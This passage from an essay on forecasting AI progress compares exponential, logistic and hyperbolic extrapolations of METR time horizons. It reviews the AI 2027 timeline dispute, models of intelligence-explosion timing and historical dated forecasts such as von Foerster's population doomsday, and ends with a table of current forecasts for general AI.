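| 8 | 170 | 256 | about 1,800 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,024 | about 210,000 |
| 12 | 446 | 4,096 | infinite |

A forecaster in year 4 has seen only the first five rows. In those rows, the logistic curve is at most 3 per cent below the exponential and the hyperbolic curve at most 13 per cent below it. The uncertainty in METR's measurements is much larger than these gaps; its upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times its central estimate. By year 8 the highest curve is almost 11 times the lowest, so even rough data would distinguish them, but that is four years after the forecast was made.

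A ceiling is especially hard to see in advance. Raising the logistic curve's ceiling from 500 to 5,000 would only raise its value in year 4 from 15.5 to 16.0. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, describes a real case in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, using a ceiling that was chosen rather than estimated from the scores. When titotal had software estimate the ceiling, the result was just above the latest score, which would mean progress on the benchmark was nearly over. He didn't believe that either. He thinks data usually can't locate a ceiling until growth has clearly passed the midpoint of the S.

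### One trend, three dates

The choice of period matters even when everyone uses an exponential. One example is forecasting the date when an AI system can complete half of the software tasks that take a person 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. A natural starting point is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update raised that model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

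A horizon of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes 4.97 doublings, because 2^4.97 is about 31.3. The forecaster then multiplies 4.97 by one of the doubling times that METR fitted. The table also shows the result if the first doubling takes that long and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Period of the fit | Doubling time | 167 hours, if the doubling time stays constant | 167 hours, if doublings shrink | Infinite, if doublings shrink |
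|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | November 2026 | May 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | May 2027 | June 2029 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | February 2028 | April 2031 |

With constant doubling times, the three dates are 17 months apart only because the fits start in different years. None of the periods is obviously the right one. The shortest has the fewest models. The longest has to combine old and new measurements because METR kept its earlier estimates for the first three models, and a single exponential fits this combined series slightly worse than it fitted the old series.

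The choice of tasks also affects the dates. Before the update, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With that figure and the older estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the middle date for the same models would have been March 2028 instead of September 2027. Later data make much less difference. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* lists fitted doubling times of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole series, which would bring the middle date forward by a week or two and the last date by about six weeks.

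The early evidence favours the fastest line. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the three lines were at about 15, 11 and 9 hours, and METR estimated that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. But METR can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, so without longer tasks nobody will be able to tell whether the horizon reaches 167 hours in February 2027.

Even a correct date would apply only to tidy software tasks. Second Thoughts compares AI skills to manufactured goods, which all get cheaper as production grows, but wind turbines more slowly than solar panels. Skills that METR doesn't test could likewise each improve more slowly than the ones it does.

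All three lines with constant doubling times are exponentials, so none of them contains a singularity. The singularities in the last column come entirely from the added assumption that doubling times keep getting shorter. That assumption moves the 167-hour date by only about three to six months, so it might seem minor to someone interested in the next two years.

### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

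The forecast behind *AI 2027* made the same assumption in some of its simulations. It predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success. In the version where doublings got shorter, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. The forecasters gave this kind of curve a probability of about 40 to 45 per cent.

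titotal objected that neither METR's data nor any strong argument supported this particular curve. To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One had shrinking doublings, and the other had a growth rate that rose gradually. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well. By 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

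titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. Part of that spread came from the threshold, since one forecaster thought a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of 1.5 months and another thought it needed 10 years.

The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which gives their views as of December 2025. They agreed that many different curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for shrinking doubling times. They also admitted that their original reasoning was underdeveloped. But they had come to think faster-than-exponential growth deserved more weight than they had given it, for reasons that don't depend on the fit.

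One of the forecasters' reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth concerns an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so if this AI's success rate never fell to the threshold at any length, its time horizon would be infinite. If developers can build such an AI with finite computing power and finitely good algorithms, the time horizon has to rise faster than exponentially at some point. titotal had called an infinite horizon absurd because, taken literally, it describes a task that would take a person forever. The forecasters reply that the AI would only have to complete every task that people can complete. They accept that its horizon might instead be extremely long but finite, which would weaken the argument.

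They also argue that long tasks resemble one another more than short ones do. An AI may need a lot of specialised knowledge to go from one-minute to two-minute tasks, but to go from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks it would mostly need to get better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long project to another. titotal doubts that this makes long tasks easier for today's models, because they learn from examples and there are many more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

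These arguments give some reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but they don't determine when. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expects the bend to become substantial at time horizons of weeks to months. METR's reliable measurements stop at 16 hours. If Lifland is right, the existing data couldn't yet show much of a bend, so a good exponential fit is little evidence against him. For the same reason, the data can't show whether each doubling will take 10 per cent less time than the last or 2 per cent less. The forecasters later adopted a central value of 8 per cent for a new model. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, changing from 10 per cent to 8 would by itself move the point where the curve reaches infinity from 45 months to 56.

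titotal also complained that the curve reaches infinity on the same day whether today's time horizon is 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters' answer is that nobody should change the horizon alone. In their reply they tie the length of a doubling to how capable the AI already is, so a system with a much shorter horizon would also start with much longer doublings, and the whole curve would move later. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but it makes the current doubling time even more important, and the table above shows how uncertain that number is.

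The model also had errors, one of which made AI's effect on research speed grow too quickly. Correcting it delayed the forecast by about nine months. That correction, others suggested by another critic, and some of the forecasters' own moved Lifland's median date from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. The forecasters see revisions of this size as normal in a young field. But the date moved by more than two years, mostly because of repairs to the model, which suggests that it depended much more on the modelling than on the data.

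Other readers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique, and its author had set the probability of the disputed curve to about zero when experimenting with the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to different views on how closely a model should have to match past data, and considers titotal too strict in several places.

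### An explosion with a random date

Nobody is sure which curve is right, but in an October 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues ask how well anyone could predict the date if the feedback model were exactly true. They replace the smooth curve with separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies AI capability by the same factor, and greater capability makes the next idea arrive sooner on average. They use the same values as in the 16.65-month example, so they measure time from the point when AI does all of the research.

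If every idea doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the expected wait for the singularity is 19 months. There is a 90 per cent chance that the wait is between 9.7 and 31.9 months. If every idea adds only 1 per cent, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and the 90 per cent range shrinks to 15.5–17.9 months.

Li and colleagues prove that as the explosion approaches, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in months but stays just as large compared with the time remaining, even for an observer who knows every parameter. This is because each idea speeds up all later ideas by the same factor, so the rest of the process is always a faster copy of the whole. If each idea doubles capability, the 90 per cent range always runs from about half the expected remaining time to about 1.7 times that. For example, once the expected doubling time has fallen to one month, the explosion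 is 4.2 months away on average, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 months.

Nobody knows the parameters, and r matters most. As an illustration, Li and colleagues return to the smooth curve with a spread of values for r that matches Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09. About 74 per cent of that spread is above 1, where an explosion eventually happens. In those cases the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. When the cases with no explosion are included, the chance of one within 17.3 months is about 37 per cent.

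The average wait, however, is infinite, even among cases where an explosion is certain. Values of r just above 1 produce enormous waits, and for long waits, doubling the length halves the probability. Waits of 20 to 40 years are therefore half as likely as waits of 10 to 20 years but last twice as long, so they add about as much to the average. Each further doubling adds about the same amount again, so the total grows without limit. A forecaster should therefore give a median and a range, because an "expected date" would be meaningless here.

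### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also work out how soon an observer could tell an accelerating process from steady exponential growth. They assume an ideal observer who sees each idea arrive and knows the initial rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. The observer decides once, after a preset number of ideas, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. The table shows how long that takes if the process is accelerating.

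| Effect of each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left | 90 per cent range for the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| Adds 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubles capability | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.85 to 2.8 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days | 2 to 19 days |

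An ideal observer could recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left if progress comes in many small steps, but only after the pace had risen about 11-fold if it comes in doublings. That is past the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' projection.

Small ideas help because they provide more data for the same amount of progress. When ideas are small, the number the observer needs is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ measures how much each idea speeds up the next. If each idea has an eighth of the effect, the observer needs four times as many, but the process gets only half as far by then, which leaves more time.

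A real observer would do worse in most respects. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that someone who doesn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no number of ideas fixed in advance is enough to detect it reliably, because it could always be too weak to detect with that many. Outsiders also see finished models instead of individual ideas, and one model may contain hundreds of ideas. But someone inside a company might have evidence that the test leaves out, such as records of how much of the research AI is doing.

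The calculation assumes that ideas are independent, that every idea is an improvement, that AI can use it immediately, and that the returns to research never change. It leaves out shortages of chips and data. The size of an idea, which accounts for most of the difference in the table, doesn't correspond to anything researchers can currently measure. The authors present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Their results are most useful as a warning that even a correct theory of the explosion, with every parameter known, could leave the date uncertain by a factor of three.

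### What short extrapolations are good for

Extrapolation can still be useful over short periods. In the example with three curves, one year after the last data point, the logistic curve is at 30, the exponential at 32 and the hyperbolic one at 40, so a forecaster who picked the wrong curve would be off by a third at most. After four years, the same mistake could put them off by a factor of almost 11. A forecast for next year therefore depends mainly on the data, but over a decade the choice of curve matters more.

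The usual alternative is intuition, which can also mislead. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made a month earlier already looked much too conservative. At that time the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. That trend also proved too low, and the steeper trend since 2024 came closer. A forecaster who mechanically extended the recent trend would have done better here than an expert who distrusted it, though this is only one case and it is easy to pick the best line afterwards.

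In the forecasters' reply, Lifland argues more broadly that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when powerful AI arrives, such as whether to spend years in law school, and that someone who ignores the question is in effect assuming it is far off. He considers his explicit models far better than his earlier, mostly intuitive estimates. An explicit model also lets critics find mistakes, as titotal did. But a model full of intuitive guesses can look more objective than it is, so modelers need to make clear which numbers come from data.

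A causal model can justify a longer forecast than a curve can, because it explains why the trend would continue or change. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicts a slowdown when the shift in spending towards reinforcement learning ends. It also argues that growth in total computing power must slow after about 2030, when further growth at the same rate would cost trillions of dollars. Readers can check both claims against company spending before the curve changes.

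If time horizons double every 89 days until the end of 2026 and every 196 days after that, the date they reach 167 hours moves only from February to March 2027. If the slowdown had already begun in the middle of 2026, that date would move to November 2027. The forecaster can then focus on when the spending shift ends.

Ord points out that a hyperbola could be accurate only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capability. In the table of curves, for example, *A* rises more than a hundredfold between years 8 and 10. He would also want the model to explain why growth was so fast. The explanation matters because researchers can test its parts separately, for example by measuring the returns to research or the value of extra AI labour, before the curve becomes steep.

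### How much warning a forecaster could give

An extrapolation can help people prepare even if it doesn't predict when a singularity will happen. The three exponential lines reached a 167-hour time horizon between 12 and 30 months after METR published its doubling times in January 2026. A company that would suffer badly if it were unprepared could plan for the earliest date and accept that it might be ready a year and a half too soon. Another company might wait to see which line the next few models followed if preparing early was expensive.

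Warning of an explosion would probably be shorter. In Li and colleagues' model with ideas that double capability, there is a 95 per cent chance that the time left before the explosion is at least 2.15 times the current expected doubling time. That gives 9.7 months of dependable warning when doublings take 4.5 months, 6.4 months when they take three, and just over two months when they take one. If a response takes a year to prepare, work on it would have to start while doublings still took about 5.6 months. The model starts when AI has taken over all of the research and doublings take 4.5 months, so the work would have to begin before then.

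Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying plans to the doubling time instead of a calendar date. For example, a government might decide to begin a year-long programme as soon as algorithmic efficiency doubles in less than six months. It would then need prompt measurements from inside the companies. A sixteen-week delay, like the one in METR's review of Anthropic's July models, would use up more than a third of a 9.7-month warning.

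## How dated forecasts have fared

In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on that day. The date, one of the best-known forecasts from a fitted curve, has just passed, and the population was about 8.3 billion. Most dates forecast for a technological singularity are still in the future, but some forecasters have revised theirs often enough to show what leads them to change their dates.

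### Why the population curve looked right

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected population estimates going back about 2,000 years and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here *N* is the population in billions and *t* is the year. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The predicted day was also von Foerster's 115th birthday, so he may not have meant the exact day too seriously, but the paper gave a margin of error of only five and a half years either way. The table compares the formula with the United Nations' later estimates.

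| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

In 1990, thirty years after the forecast's publication, the population was slightly ahead of schedule. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and was falling, while the formula required 2.7 per cent in 1990 and about 14 per cent in 2020. The forecast's margin of error allowed for noise in the data but not for the possibility that growth would stop following the curve.

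In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that the long acceleration happened because more people have more ideas, and the resulting better technology feeds still more people. By Ord's summary, growth had risen roughly in proportion to population over the last million years. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By about 1500, the larger regions, which could support more people, had more advanced technology.

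The loop broke because better technology stopped leading to more people. As incomes and education rose, families had fewer children, which Kremer's model allowed for and von Foerster's formula did not. The trend was real, but the forecast failed because the mechanism behind the trend changed. Li and colleagues point out that hyperbolic growth is now back as a hypothesis about software. Better algorithms can add AI researchers without more births, so falling birth rates don't count against this version. But they do show that a feedback loop can run for thousands of years and then stop within a few decades.

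David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applied a similar idea to the world economy. He fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth in recent decades has been slower. Roodman took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and that something missing from the model would have to prevent output from becoming infinite.

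### Vinge, Kurzweil and the dates still to come

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his date was wrong, but his account of what would follow from building one remains untested.

Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and the range has four years left. Walsh quotes another of his claims, that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, or by 2023. This claim fails as a forecast because its definition leaves no way to score it. If someone builds a superhuman AI in 2028 with chips and methods much like those of 2023, Vinge's supporters could argue that the means existed on time, and if nobody does, critics could argue that they never existed.

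Ray Kurzweil's two main forecasts, human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, are also not yet due. The first has an unusually clear test, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each question the machine and several people for two hours at a time. A win for Kurzweil would show that a machine can pass for a person in conversation, but not that his reasons for expecting the singularity in 2045 are sound.

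One of those reasons was a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. Kurzweil drew it from 15 lists by different authors. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled one of them, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that choosing milestones is a matter of judgement and that the lists were not independent. He also argued that the milestones could fit an S-curve, in which case the pace of change would already be near its peak.

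Such a chart is easy to produce by accident. Suppose a historian remembers one great event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago. The gaps are 900 and 90 years, and if they keep shrinking tenfold, the events converge on the present day. A historian in 1900 who remembered events at the same intervals would have seen them converge on 1900. Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes mainly from projections of computing power, though, so this problem weakens his claim about a universal trend more than the date.

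### The moving dates of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, provides a better record because it publishes and explains its revisions. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its forecasters already expected slower progress than the title implies. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a co-author wrote that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario. The co-author suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving that quickly.

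The table tracks forecasts by Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The events they forecast have changed over time. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI good enough that the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
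|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work: 2031 |
| July 2025 | | The same: 2033 |
| November 2025 | | The same: 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029 | Automated coder: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same: mid-2028 | The same: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | The same: November 2027 | The same: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 |

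In 2025, Lifland moved his date later, mostly because the original model had errors and METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The group then rebuilt the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

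In 2026 the dates came forward again. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, a change that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes to METR's revised time horizons and to new models that stayed on the faster trend. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. This second change owes more to judgement than to extrapolation. At a doubling every four months, it brings the date forward by about six months even if the trend stays the same.

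By August the forecasters wanted a method that didn't depend on such a threshold, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolated AI's uplift to coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coders twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift's excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

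The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Kokotajlo regarded an uplift of 1.04, from a later METR study, as close to a lower bound. Starting from that value, the same calculation gives spring 2030. If the excess instead doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after an adjustment, his starting value of 2 would give November 2027. The forecasters were encouraged that their three methods, using time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for the automated coder. But Lifland's 80 per cent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

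### How the authors graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters concluded that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario has AI reach superhuman coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that speed, reaching superhuman coding would take 35 months, until early 2028.

Results varied widely across the measures behind the average. Second Thoughts objected that most of the 65 per cent came from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. Revenue was 80 per cent of the prediction and later overtook it, according to a reply from the scenario's side. Uplift, which drives the scenario's explosion, was only 17 per cent of the prediction.

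The AI Futures Project attributes the low score to the forecasters' starting from too high an estimate of uplift in early 2025, because METR's trial had not yet come out when the scenario was published. Progress during the year was substantial, but it started from a lower base than they had assumed. The forecasters add that they wish they had better estimates of uplift, and that the grade on it was arguably too harsh.

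In August the forecasters put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. In November they concluded that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift and overall speed are different measures, but both are meant to track the same feedback loop, and within a year the forecasters' assessment of that loop had gone from far behind schedule to ahead of it. AI probably did become much more useful to researchers during 2026, but some of the change must come from the difficulty of measuring its effect, so the latest estimate could also be wrong by a lot.

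### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused the largest revision so far. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. In their August model, the chance of reaching that speed by November was less than 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

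Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median for the superhuman researcher had been around 2030. In August, Lifland gave only a 10 per cent chance that an automated coder, an easier milestone, would arrive before June 2027. His new central forecast is therefore close to the edge of his old range, which suggests that it could shift by as much again.

The November update applies several methods:

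- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty in the inputs.
- Extending the rise in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027.
- Extending staff's reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. The date moves later if the runs also have to match a lower estimate for May.

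The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, so a superhuman researcher in 2027 would require only that the recent pace continue. The forecasters' expectations for the period after that depend on feedback from AI self-improvement. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economic modeller Karthik Tadepalli retreats from his earlier endorsement of METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If experimental compute had doubled relative to its trend, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast.

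Tadepalli also tests the claims about productivity by asking what people would give up to keep their AI. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, as one version of the calculation requires, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of headcount or 30 per cent of the team's computing power to keep frontier AI rather than return to GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent. He thinks the real effect is only a little larger. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and the answers come from a different company, so they weaken METR's estimate but don't refute it.

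Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with records of real work. Between June and October, the length of research task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. If Naam is right, the benchmark trend can continue and still give a wrong date, because the benchmark measures different tasks from those in the forecast. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so the comparison can't show whether Anthropic's research is an exception.

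Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave a forecast with a shorter deadline. In *Paul Christiano*, a transcript Patel (2026) published on 16 November, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little chance of controlling it. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers take no precautions that significantly slow them. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

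Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that such short deadlines remain unusual even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, most of whom expect them in a few years rather than a few months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year, and against plans that assume they won't.

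### What a missed date would prove

Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* that forecasters like Christiano should lose some credibility if superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027. But he thinks they should lose only about as much as the statistician Nate Silver would have lost in 2016 if Hillary Clinton had won after Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance.

A rough calculation supports him. The Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an explosion driven by software alone over the next three years, or about 5 per cent a year if spread evenly. If we treat such an explosion and the arrival of superintelligence as the same event, Christiano gave a 67 per cent chance to a year without it and Erdil gave 95 per cent. An uneventful year should therefore shift the odds between their views by a factor of only 1.4 in Erdil's favour. The arrival of superintelligence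 would shift them by a factor of more than six in Christiano's.

By the same standard, the AI Futures Project's August model failed seriously if METR's estimate is right, because something happened to which the model had assigned a very low probability. At the bottom of METR's range, with a total acceleration of 1.3 times and AI responsible for 80 per cent of it, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, leaving a much smaller discrepancy to explain.

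Both sets of November forecasts also depend on development continuing at full speed. That condition is reasonable, since the forecasters want companies to slow down and hope their warnings will help, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. Anthropic has already delayed one training run, and if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, people will disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition was never met. To keep the forecast testable, the forecasters would need to say in advance how much of a slowdown would void it, and how many months a smaller one should add to the date.

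### Errors in the other direction

Forecasters have also expected progress to be slower than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong records in forecasting competitions, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt and METR's team had also expected much less acceleration in 2026 than METR later reported.

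An older forecast shows where such an error can come from. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated when there would be enough computing power for AI that transforms the economy, with a median date of about 2050. A later review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that her forecast and a related one were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. But both assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, that means a 243-fold gain instead of a 3.7-fold one. Cotra's number came mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task.

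Her mechanism, in which more effective computing power produces more capable AI, held up well, but she got one of the trends wrong. This is the reverse of von Foerster's error, and a forecaster can fix it by measuring the trend again without abandoning the model.

The AI Futures Project may have made a similar mistake when it rebuilt its model to assume less help from AI. If METR is right, that help grew faster within the following year than even the forecasters' most aggressive settings allowed. The original scenario, which they had marked down for exaggerating this help, would then have been more accurate for late 2026 than the rebuilt model.

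These cases show that cautious forecasts are not necessarily more accurate, but they don't justify moving every forecast earlier. Benchmark scores have exceeded expectations more clearly than practical results have, so a forecaster who expects scores to do so again still has to estimate how much else will change as a result.

### The present spread of dates

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
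|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 by November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
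| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The range of more than twenty years overstates the disagreement, because the forecasts are for different events. In its July 2026 question list, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had dates four years apart for two versions of general AI. About 1,800 people forecast the first and 1,900 the second. The first version requires a system to pass a few tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second also requires robotic skills such as assembling a model car. Someone could consistently accept both dates and also expect an AI in 2027 that is superhuman at AI research but still poor at manual tasks.

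The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is more demanding than the first of these in another way, because it requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The experts' median of 2050 is also conditional on such an AI arriving before 2100, to which they give an 80 per cent chance. Without that condition, the date by which they consider it as likely as not would be later. The institute ran the survey in April and May 2026, so neither it nor the Metaculus figures can reflect METR's November report.

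Some forecasters do disagree about the same event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Erdil gives a probability of around 20 per cent that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50. They differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Kokotajlo expects today's limitations, such as how much data AI needs in order to learn, to disappear quickly once research is fully automated. Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence in that.

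Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that are easier to check than the arrival of superintelligence. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
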